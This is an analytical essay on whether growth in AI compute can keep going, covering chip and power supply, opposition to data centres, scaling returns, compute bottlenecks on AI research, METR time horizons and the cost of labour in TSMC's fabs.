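Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028. Dwarkesh Patel asked him why the world would add only 80 in 2028 if compute is so valuable, and Dylan replied that 80 was the most optimistic figure he could defend. The table starts from Epoch AI's estimate that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment.

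| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigawatts added | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Growth in yearly additions | – | 67% | 40% |
| Total at the end of the year | 60 | 110 | 180 |
| Growth in the total | 100% | 83% | 64% |

Each year's addition is 20 gigawatts larger than the previous year's, so the total grows faster than linearly, but by a smaller percentage every year. If the total grew exponentially at the 2026 rate, doubling every year, it would reach 240 gigawatts by the end of 2028 instead of 180.

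Patel's figures can be roughly reconciled with the seven-month doubling time that Cunningham and colleagues cite, because his figures measure electricity and the doubling time is for calculations per second. The doubling time comes from Epoch AI, which found that the total computing capacity of AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If performance per watt doubles each year, roughly in line with Patel's estimate for the newest chips, 50 gigawatts in 2027 would provide 3.3 times as much computing power as 30 gigawatts in 2026, and 70 gigawatts in 2028 would provide 2.8 times as much as in 2027.

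The seven-month figure is also somewhat out of date, because it includes the surge that followed ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If that rate continues, growth in total computing power will slow to match it. Growth in sales may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown could be chance or a lull before Rubin chips arrive.

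Epoch AI also estimates that quarterly spending on chips rose from about $39 billion at the end of 2024 to $60 billion a year later, or 56 per cent after inflation, while performance per dollar rose by about 80 per cent. Together, these increases made the computing power sold in a quarter 2.8 times as large. Better chips contributed more than additional money did, although performance per dollar improved unusually fast in 2025, compared with an average improvement of 49 per cent since 2023.

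A rising price per chip therefore doesn't always mean that money is being wasted. Nvidia's GB300 costs about five and a half times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful. That figure may understate the improvement for AI agents, which need fast memory and fast connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

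If the yearly additions kept rising by 20 gigawatts and performance per watt kept doubling every year, the computing power added each year would grow 2.6-fold in 2029, 2.4-fold in 2030 and closer and closer to twofold after that. Eventually, nearly all the growth would come from better chips. If chips stopped improving, growth in 2030 would be only 22 per cent. To grow faster, the industry would have to build fabs faster. Epoch AI argues that with AI capital spending already near $1 trillion a year, producing compute much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

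### A loop that runs on public money

China's chip industry depends much less on what AI earns. The state pays for a large part of its expansion because it wants chips that no foreign government can withhold, and it can keep paying while the fabs lose money. In 2024, Dylan Patel said that China had recently provided about 48 per cent of revenue at ASML and 45 per cent at Applied Materials, an American toolmaker. Yet Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself. The country was buying far more chipmaking equipment than its AI companies could have justified.

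None of the equipment from ASML was EUV. Patel expects that by 2030 China will make its own older, non-EUV machines, perhaps 100 a year, and will have working EUV machines but not yet be able to mass-produce them. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working EUV machine to mass production.

If AI revenue grows as fast as developers hope, Patel expects the United States and its allies to stay ahead, because their companies will have the money to keep expanding. If it grows more slowly, American investors may stop funding new fabs while the Chinese state continues to fund them. China's expansion would not pay for itself, since taxpayers would cover the losses, but China could keep adding fabs through a slump that stopped the revenue–compute loop elsewhere.

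## Electricity, building sites and political permission

A finished chip adds nothing to the revenue–compute loop until it has electricity, cooling and a building. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that by 2027 a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Operators also have to remove as much heat from each rack as 30 gas boilers produce.

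If a gigawatt of servers and networking costs $45 billion and lasts five years, each month it sits idle waiting for a site wastes about $750 million. The owner therefore has to start work on the site before the chips are made. A fab with spare capacity can deliver chips in about four months, but a data centre usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and its power supply can take much longer.

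### Building for next year's chips

A growing industry has to prepare sites for more chips than it is installing. Dylan Patel imagines one that adds 100 gigawatts this year, 150 next year and 200 the year after. If buildings take a year and power plants take two, this year's work looks like this:

| | Chips to install | Buildings to put up | Power plants to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing industry | 100 GW | 150 GW | 200 GW |
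| Industry that adds 100 GW every year | 100 GW | 100 GW | 100 GW |

If the building for a gigawatt costs $10 billion and the power supply $5 billion, the steady industry spends $1.5 trillion a year on sites. The growing one spends $2.5 trillion this year, two-thirds more, although each has only 100 gigawatts of new chips to earn money with.

The longer the wait for power equipment, the further ahead buyers must predict AI revenue. A gas turbine ordered now would arrive in 2031. If yearly additions kept rising as Patel forecasts, the world would add 130 gigawatts that year, more than four times this year's 30. Somebody would have to order the power equipment for that today and trust that AI companies will earn enough to use it. Ordering too much would cost less than it would with chips, because power plants last about 30 years and other customers can use the electricity.

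### How long the queues are

The waits for transformers, turbines and grid connections in this table come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the IEA (Spencer and Singh, 2026). The right-hand column is an inference.

| What the site needs | Typical wait | What more money can do within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 12–18 months | Pay for more crews and longer shifts |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | Outbid other buyers |
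| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Buy another customer's place in the queue |
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places | Very little, unless the rules change |
| New electricians | 4–5 years of apprenticeship | Draw trained people from other work |

GE Vernova, an American turbine maker, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July and was taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). It shipped 3 gigawatts of turbines in a quarter in which it signed contracts for 20 (Jaffe, 2026). At 3 gigawatts a quarter, the backlog would take nearly ten years to clear, so GE Vernova would have to roughly double its output to meet the 2031 delivery dates. Siemens Energy had another 69 gigawatts on order and Mitsubishi 35. Many of these turbines will go to ordinary power companies. By November GE Vernova's orders were still strong but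 had slowed, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*.

Patel says some people have bought turbines just to resell them to data-centre builders. Reselling helps AI companies by moving turbines to whoever will pay most, but it doesn't produce more of them.

Much of the delay in grid connections, by contrast, comes from rules. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind farms, solar farms, batteries and data centres, are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA thinks that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect.

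Flexibility works because many grids run short of power for only a few hours a year. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre agrees to switch off for 100 hours a year in return for a grid connection a year sooner. At a rent of $12.5 billion a year, the lost hours cost about $140 million annually, while the extra year brings in $12.5 billion. Developers would take that deal, but a regulator or grid operator has to offer it.

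Labour is harder to judge. Higher wages can bring electricians to data centres from house-building and factories almost at once, but training new ones takes years. Builders can also buy electrical rooms and cooling units already assembled in factories, which leaves less work to do on site. Most large AI sites are at least close to a supply of workers. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, found that 19 of the 21 under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

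### Power plants beside the data centre

A developer that can't wait for the grid can generate its own electricity. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of projects in the United States that would burn gas at data centres. But satellite images suggest that land clearing or construction has begun on only about a fifth of these projects, according to the IEA.

Such a site has no grid to fall back on when a turbine breaks down, and its chips' power draw can swing by more than half of the site's capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers therefore need 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Turbines are scarce, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is faster for the industry as a whole. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, less than the compute that Patel expects the world to add in 2026 alone.

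Small nuclear reactors will come later still. By the end of 2025, data-centre companies had signed agreements for 45 gigawatts of such capacity, but the IEA expects the first reactors to start running only around 2030.

The cost of power is unlikely to stop developers from building data centres. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $880 million a year, or 7 per cent of what the compute rents for, so even a doubling of the price would matter little to the developer. Spencer and Singh put the cost of a leading AI data centre at five to ten times that of a nuclear plant of the same capacity, so even nuclear power would add only 10 to 20 per cent to the initial investment. Getting a site running a year earlier can be worth more than the power plant costs.

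### Voters turn against data centres

American states spent years competing for data centres, and at least 37 offered tax incentives in late 2025. About 32 per cent of the bills Bernard had reviewed by the summer of 2025 dealt with incentives for building, but only 11 per cent of the newer ones did (*Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, 2026). In July 2026 New York became the first state to stop new large data centres, for up to a year (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul did this by pausing state environmental permits (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). By August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026).

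Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s figures of at least 20 data centre projects cancelled in the first quarter of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled over three years. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) also includes delayed projects, and reports 75 projects worth about $130 billion in that quarter alone. The total for 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*.

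If the $130 billion includes chips, it represents less than 3 gigawatts. If it covers only buildings and power supply, it represents nearly 9, at roughly $15 billion a gigawatt. Patel says about 70 per cent of new capacity goes to the United States, or some 21 gigawatts in 2026, so disputes in a single quarter affected the equivalent of between an eighth and two-fifths of a year's growth in American capacity. Many of those projects will still go ahead, later or in another town, but others won't. Fortune (2026) describes a developer that gave up on a 250-megawatt data centre after zoning changes delayed it and residents protested about water, air pollution and costs.

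*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests in the elections of 3 November. They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria, and rejected several proposals to allow building on particular sites. Nine of the votes were not binding, and these towns are not a fair sample of the country, because data centres tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry about them. But opposition extends beyond these towns. In Ohio, which held about half the contests, a poll found 71 per cent of people in favour of a temporary ban on new data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

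The new governors matter more than the local votes, because a developer can avoid a hostile town more easily than a hostile state. *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (Data Center Watch, 2026) found that 12 of the 34 governors elected by the day after the election supported some kind of ban or moratorium. Incoming governors in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Michigan and New Mexico have called for pauses or conditional restrictions. These are campaign promises, and most would need a legislature or a regulator to act. New York has gone further. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that at the start of December a bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to Governor Hochul.

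### Who pays for the wires

Much of the anger is about electricity bills. Suppose a grid has yearly costs of $10 billion and sells 100 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data centre then uses another 10 billion kilowatt-hours. If the existing plants and lines can supply it, the same costs are spread over more electricity and the price falls to 9.1 cents. If the grid needs new plants and lines costing $2 billion a year, the price rises to 10.9 cents for everyone.

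Kauf compared American states and several other countries between 2019 and 2024 and found that electricity prices did not necessarily rise where demand grew. The IEA warns that data centres are a difficult case because they are large, they arrive quickly, and nobody knows in advance how much power they will use. If a utility builds for a data centre that opens late or half empty, other customers may have to pay for the unused equipment.

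A regulator can prevent this by charging the data centre for the new plants and lines. In the example, the data centre would pay $2 billion a year and everyone else's price would stay at 10 cents. The US House of Representatives has overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider such charges, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). AI developers could afford to pay, but money would not satisfy people who object to the noise, the water use or AI itself. Bernard thinks the campaign against data centres has merged with a wider backlash against AI.

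### Whether sites run out before chips

The IEA thinks shortages make very fast growth less likely in the next few years. It expects data centres of all kinds to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The increase equals about 53 gigawatts running day and night. This is hard to reconcile with Patel's forecast, which comes to 150 gigawatts of new compute by the end of 2028. Data centres rarely draw all the power they are built for, but even if the new ones averaged half, they would use 75 gigawatts, well above the IEA's figure and two years earlier.

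Some of the disagreement is about chips, however. Spencer and Singh cite estimates that the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027, half of what Patel expects for 2027. If these estimates are right, memory will limit growth first, and the industry will need fewer new sites than Patel's forecast implies.

Construction delays are already happening. In February the research firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the data centres due in 2026 could be late, and that up to 11 gigawatts of them showed no sign of construction, according to Axios. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to nearly triple their compute over the year, so the customers willing to pay most seem to have secured data-centre space.

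Developers can also build abroad, but fewer sites are ready than the announcements suggest. Spencer and Singh put all planned projects at almost 10 gigawatts in the Middle East and more than 6 in Southeast Asia, which together is about half of what the world is adding in 2026. Many of these projects are at an early stage. The Middle East has also become riskier, with the IEA reporting attacks on data centres in conflict zones. In the United States, developers have begun to sue over blocked projects and have won some early cases, according to TechRadar.

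A power shortage would also limit growth in compute less than growth in power capacity, because new chips do much more work per watt. The owner of a full site can replace old chips with new ones and get several times the compute from the same power connection. This means discarding working chips, which makes sense only when power is scarcer than chips. Compute at existing sites could then keep growing, but only as fast as chips improved and fabs could supply replacements.

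Until the end of 2027, memory looks like the tighter limit worldwide, and scarce power mostly affects who gets to use the chips and where. What happens after that depends on turbines ordered now and on whether governments change connection rules. Permission is the hardest of these limits to predict. Developers can pay a town's electricity bills or move a project to the next county, but they can't do much if a state refuses, and pauses can last. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and Spencer and Singh report that it has since invited applications for just 200 megawatts. If Texas and a few other large states did the same, the chips would still be made on time, but many of them would have no data centre to run in.

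## Whether more computing power makes models better at the work that counts

A developer can use more chips to do larger training runs, to run experiments that lead to better algorithms, or to run more copies of a model and let each copy work longer. Researchers know most about the returns to larger training runs.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models, they find that the score rises by about 15 points when training compute increases tenfold, or about 6.5 points for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of compute. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

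By some older estimates they cite, one more point on the index is worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Ten times the training compute would then be worth 9 to 90 times as many copies. The range is too wide for a developer to use in deciding how to divide its chips, but it suggests why developers keep paying for larger training runs, since they pay for each run once and every copy benefits.

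### Ten times the compute for each step

A developer might have to go from 1 unit of compute to 10 to gain the first 15 points, from 10 to 100 to gain the next 15, and from 100 to 1,000 to gain the 15 after that. This pattern has held over many orders of magnitude. A common explanation is that models learn frequent patterns first and rare ones later. A grammatical rule appears on every page, while a particular fault in a pump might appear once in ten million pages. If a pattern is ten times rarer, a model needs about ten times as much training text to encounter it as many times.

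Better chips lower the cost, because each dollar buys about 49 per cent more computing power every year. Better algorithms could lower it much more. A widely used estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is that they cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. The table shows how spending on training would have to change to gain 15 points.

| Time taken to gain 15 points | Only chips improve | Chips and algorithms improve |
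|---|---|---|
| One year | 6.7 times as much | 2.2 times as much |
| Two years | 4.5 times as much | Half as much |
| Three years | 3.0 times as much | A ninth as much |

Suppose a training run now costs $1 billion, each step takes two years, and only chips improve. After four steps, or eight years, a run would cost $410 billion. If each step added $50 billion to yearly revenue, the developer would then be earning $200 billion a year more than now, about half the cost of the run. To keep up with costs, revenue has to multiply with each step, as compute does. Revenue has multiplied recently, but customers can't multiply their spending many more times.

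If algorithms improve threefold a year whatever happens to compute, the developer hardly needs the additional revenue. Much of the argument about the loop therefore depends on whether algorithms would keep improving if compute stopped growing.

### Algorithms that need larger computers

By the same widely used estimate, better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

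Most of the missing gain seems to come from an invention whose advantage grows with the amount of compute used. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the size of training runs in 2023 gives a gain of about 350 times. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

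Those large figures are extrapolations. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. The experiments also leave out better training data, which may have contributed a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* searched the historical record for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. Even so, the direct comparison of the two designs is good evidence that the benefit of at least one very important algorithm depended on scale.

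Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and let capability be T times the smaller of the two. If both are 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves capability at 100, but doubling T as well raises it to 400. In this case, a developer whose researchers found a better algorithm would have to wait for more chips to benefit from it.

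But researchers may have found these algorithms because compute was growing. A method that helps only on a computer ten times larger is worth looking for if that computer will arrive in two years. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work on the machines they already have. We can't tell from history how well they would do, because compute grew throughout the period.

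### Replacing experiments with researchers

AI can do some of the research too, so a developer short of chips for experiments might compensate with far more research labour. Researchers could then choose experiments more carefully, or learn more from small ones. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, more labour achieves nothing without more experiments. If it is above 1, more labour can keep increasing research effort even when the number of experiments stays fixed.

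*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity from spending by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. With computing power as the input, the elasticity is 2.58, which means that computing power and researchers' labour can easily replace each other.

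The answer changes if researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though chips became cheaper. When the input is the number of such experiments, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The table shows why this matters. It gives total research effort relative to its starting level, calculated with Whitfill and Wu's formula. Experiments are held fixed, and the equal weights for labour and experiments are invented.

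| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

We can't tell from the data which row is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The ratio may well have changed over the decade, and if it did, both results could be wrong.

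Newer evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was given inside access to Anthropic. METR thinks AI may have doubled the speed of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders can't check the reasoning well, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

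Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this counts against the strictest view of the compute bottleneck, because progress accelerated when research labour had sped up but compute growth had not. That rules out the bottom row of the table, but not the row above, where ten times the labour nearly doubles research effort and the next tenfold increase adds almost nothing. Davidson also thinks compute could become a bottleneck later.

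AI researchers need chips as well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. At that rate, 250 working days would come to nearly $6 million per researcher, and the chips that run the agents can't run experiments at the same time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but that other bottlenecks will probably keep research as a whole from speeding up as much.

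### What a compute slowdown would delay

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how this measure would respond to slower compute growth. In their model, a longer horizon comes from more training compute or better algorithms, and better algorithms come from more compute for experiments. Everything then depends on compute:

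growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

At OpenAI, horizons and research compute grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so the constant c is close to 1. Whitfill and colleagues also compared large and small models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with training compute roughly in line with the formula, with some levelling off among the largest models.

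If the formula is applied to OpenAI's spending plans at the time, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, models would reach a horizon of one working month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

Horizons have since grown faster than either forecast. In METR's latest results, horizons double about every 3.6 months and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that pace, models would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in nine or ten months.

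Some of the acceleration may still come from compute. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly tripled their electrical capacity in 2026, and new chips do more computation per watt, so their computing power may have grown about fivefold. The table applies the formula with c = 1.

| Yearly growth in a developer's computing power | Horizon doubles every | From 27 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 5.2 months | 14 months |
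| 3.3-fold, OpenAI's rough average for 2018–2025 | 7 months | 18 months |
| Twofold | 12 months | 32 months |

Even fivefold growth doesn't explain a doubling time of 3.6 months. Davidson suggests that AI progress also became easier when developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. AI's own research labour, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out of their formula, may have helped too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizon, predicted that AI would do a substantial share of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

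But compute growth at leading developers will be hard to sustain. Dylan Patel's forecasts imply that the world's total compute will grow by a smaller percentage each year. A developer can grow faster than the total only by taking a larger share, and OpenAI and Anthropic may soon have most of the world's compute. If their compute growth slows and AI labour can't replace the experiments they would otherwise have run, horizons would grow more slowly, even though they are now growing faster than ever.

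### How much a 27-hour horizon means

The horizon's growth rate is more certain than its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, the horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour result anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. In an earlier version of the tests, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

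The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The figures for everyday work are much lower. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, so their horizon on such work is probably no more than a few hours. The agents succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but only 25 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. For the same models, the length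 extrapolated from benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal measurement and 41 times Google's.

Some of that gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, or that the researcher explained badly. But unclear requests are part of most jobs. Benchmark tasks have complete instructions and automatic scoring, so they are a poor guide to work that has neither.

### Fast at code, slower at faulty machines

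Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful for other valuable work. The software loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could keep getting better at making AI research more efficient while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly. They admit that this division is too simple, since narrow progress would probably include much of mathematics and programming in general.

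The reason to expect such a gap is that some answers take much longer to check than others. If a server can test a program in a minute, it can check over 500,000 attempts in a year. Now suppose a model has to find out why an EUV machine prints blurred patterns, and that testing each diagnosis takes four hours because someone has to replace a part, restart the machine and measure a wafer. A machine used for nothing else could test only about 2,200 diagnoses in a year. Some faults appear only in finished chips, months after the machine caused them. The developer can also rent another thousand servers for programming practice much more easily than it can borrow another EUV machine.

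Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warns that progress may have accelerated less on work whose answers are harder to check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

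Models are getting better at some kinds of judgement, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions about how to proceed with AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But all of this work is done on a computer and concerns AI, the subject its developers know best.

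Narrow progress can keep the revenue–compute loop going for a long time, because companies pay well for software. But a model that programs better won't necessarily be better at keeping a fab running, even with a robot to do the physical work.

### Learning from a few faults

Narrow progress could spread to other work if AI researchers discovered a better way to learn. People don't need 500,000 attempts to understand a new machine. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI trying only to improve its benchmark scores might invent algorithms that learn from very little data and keep learning while they work. Such a model could start in a fab as a trainee does, by reading the manuals and watching for a few weeks, so the high cost of each test would matter much less.

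A developer and a chipmaker could test whether progress in AI research is reaching the fab. They would choose a type of machine that the models have never encountered, with a record of past faults and their confirmed causes. They would then count how many examples each new model needs to diagnose fresh faults as accurately as an experienced technician. If successive models needed 10,000 examples, then 2,000, then 300, the progress would be reaching the fab. It would not be if they still needed 10,000 despite becoming much better at programming. The developer would have to keep all other data about that machine out of training, since otherwise a better result might only mean that the developer had bought more records.

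Without such a discovery, developers could still teach models fab work by collecting data for each kind of job separately. They would have to persuade chipmakers to share closely guarded records, and pay workers to describe what they notice and why they act on it. How long that would take depends on how many different jobs there are in a fab and how much they have in common.

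## The human work in making a chip

At the end of 2025, TSMC employed 90,557 people. About half were engineers and other professionals, and just over a quarter were technicians. The rest were managers, clerks and assistant engineers. Half of the workforce had a master's degree.

TSMC can process at least 17 million wafers a year and has about 6,400 employees for every 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity. At that ratio, a new fab for 50,000 wafers a month would create about 3,200 jobs. Some of those would be in research or at head office, but an advanced fab probably needs more people per wafer because each wafer goes through more steps.

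A fab also depends on many people whom the chipmaker doesn't employ:

| Workers | Usual employer | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineers | Chipmaker | Adjust the temperature, pressure, chemicals and timing of one kind of step |
| Yield engineers | Chipmaker | Trace faulty chips back to the cause |
| Equipment technicians | Chipmaker | Clean, repair and recalibrate machines |
| Operators | Chipmaker | Watch over groups of machines and respond to alarms |
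| Field engineers | Toolmaker | Install machines and fix the faults that the fab's technicians can't |
| Construction crews | Contractors | Build the clean room and its supplies of power, pure water and gases |
| Makers of tools, optics and chemicals | ASML, Zeiss and thousands of others | Produce what the fab buys |

If an etching machine starts to cut slightly too deep, much of the response is already automatic. TSMC uses AI to spot failing equipment, inspect wafers for defects, and estimate some measurements from other data instead of taking them, so the fault may be found quickly. The software that decides where each batch of wafers goes can then send the next ones to a different machine. An automated transport system carries them there, usually along overhead rails.

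A technician still has to open a faulty machine, clean it or replace a part, and close it again without letting in dust. A process engineer then runs test wafers and adjusts the settings until the cut is right. If nobody noticed the fault for weeks, a yield engineer has to work out which of several hundred steps ruined the finished chips.

Process engineers often know one step extremely well and little else. In 2024 Patel described an engineer who works only on how hydrogen fluoride etches and may not know what the finished chip does. A small change in pressure or temperature can change the result, and engineers have to adjust the whole sequence of machines to produce many working chips that run fast and use little power. Patel says the engineers rely heavily on intuition, although many have doctorates in physics or chemistry.

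Lithography machines need maintenance from field engineers employed by ASML, the company that makes them. Dylan Patel explained in a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the wafer and the plate that carries the pattern move in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity, and that each layer has to line up with the last to within about 3 nanometres. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, the engineers use AI to diagnose faults, which can make preventive maintenance more efficient.

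TSMC shipped 16 per cent more wafers in 2025 than in 2024, with only 2 per cent more technicians. Its capacity grew by only about 3 per cent, so most of the increase came from running existing fabs closer to full, and the figures are weak evidence of rapid automation. The number of technicians seems to depend on how many machines there are, rather than how busy they are. TSMC is also introducing robots, as well as wearable devices that let colleagues elsewhere help with a job.

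### What labour costs TSMC

Making its chips cost TSMC NT$1,528 billion (about $49 billion) in 2025, according to its *Letter to Shareholders*. The amounts for employees and depreciation come from its *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*. Depreciation is the part of the price of machines and buildings that the company counts as a cost for that year.

| Manufacturing cost, 2025 | NT$ billion | Share |
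|---|---|---|
| Employees | 236 | 15.4% |
| Depreciation | 638 | 41.8% |
| Everything else, such as materials, electricity and spare parts | 654 | 42.8% |

If labour in the fabs became free and nothing else changed, costs would fall by 15.4 per cent, and the same money would pay for 18 per cent more chips (1 ÷ (1 − 0.154) = 1.18). If TSMC's researchers, managers and sales staff also worked for nothing, the company would save 21 per cent of all its operating costs, and the same money would pay for 27 per cent more chips. Either gain would happen only once, while AI chips improve by more than that every year.

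Even the 15 per cent figure partly reflects the AI boom, because about a quarter of what TSMC spent on employees was profit-sharing, which rises when chips sell well. If factory staff got a proportional share, excluding it would reduce labour to about 12 per cent of manufacturing cost. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year* reports average pay in Taiwan of over $30,000 for production workers and over $60,000 for engineers, apparently before most bonuses.

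TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025), which models wafer costs down to individual machines and steps, puts labour's share far lower, at less than 2 per cent, and equipment's at well over two-thirds. If labour were free, the same money would then buy only 2 per cent more chips. Some of the difference is probably because TSMC's accounts include packaging, bonuses and old fabs whose machines the company has already written off, all of which raise labour's share.

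TechInsights uses its low figure for labour's share of costs to explain why processing a wafer costs TSMC less than 10 per cent more in Arizona than in Taiwan. If American workers cost three times as much, a labour share of 2 per cent adds 4 per cent to the cost of a wafer, while a share of 15 per cent would add 30 per cent. For TSMC as a whole, I would trust the company's accounts over a model, but labour's share in a new advanced fab is probably well below 15 per cent.

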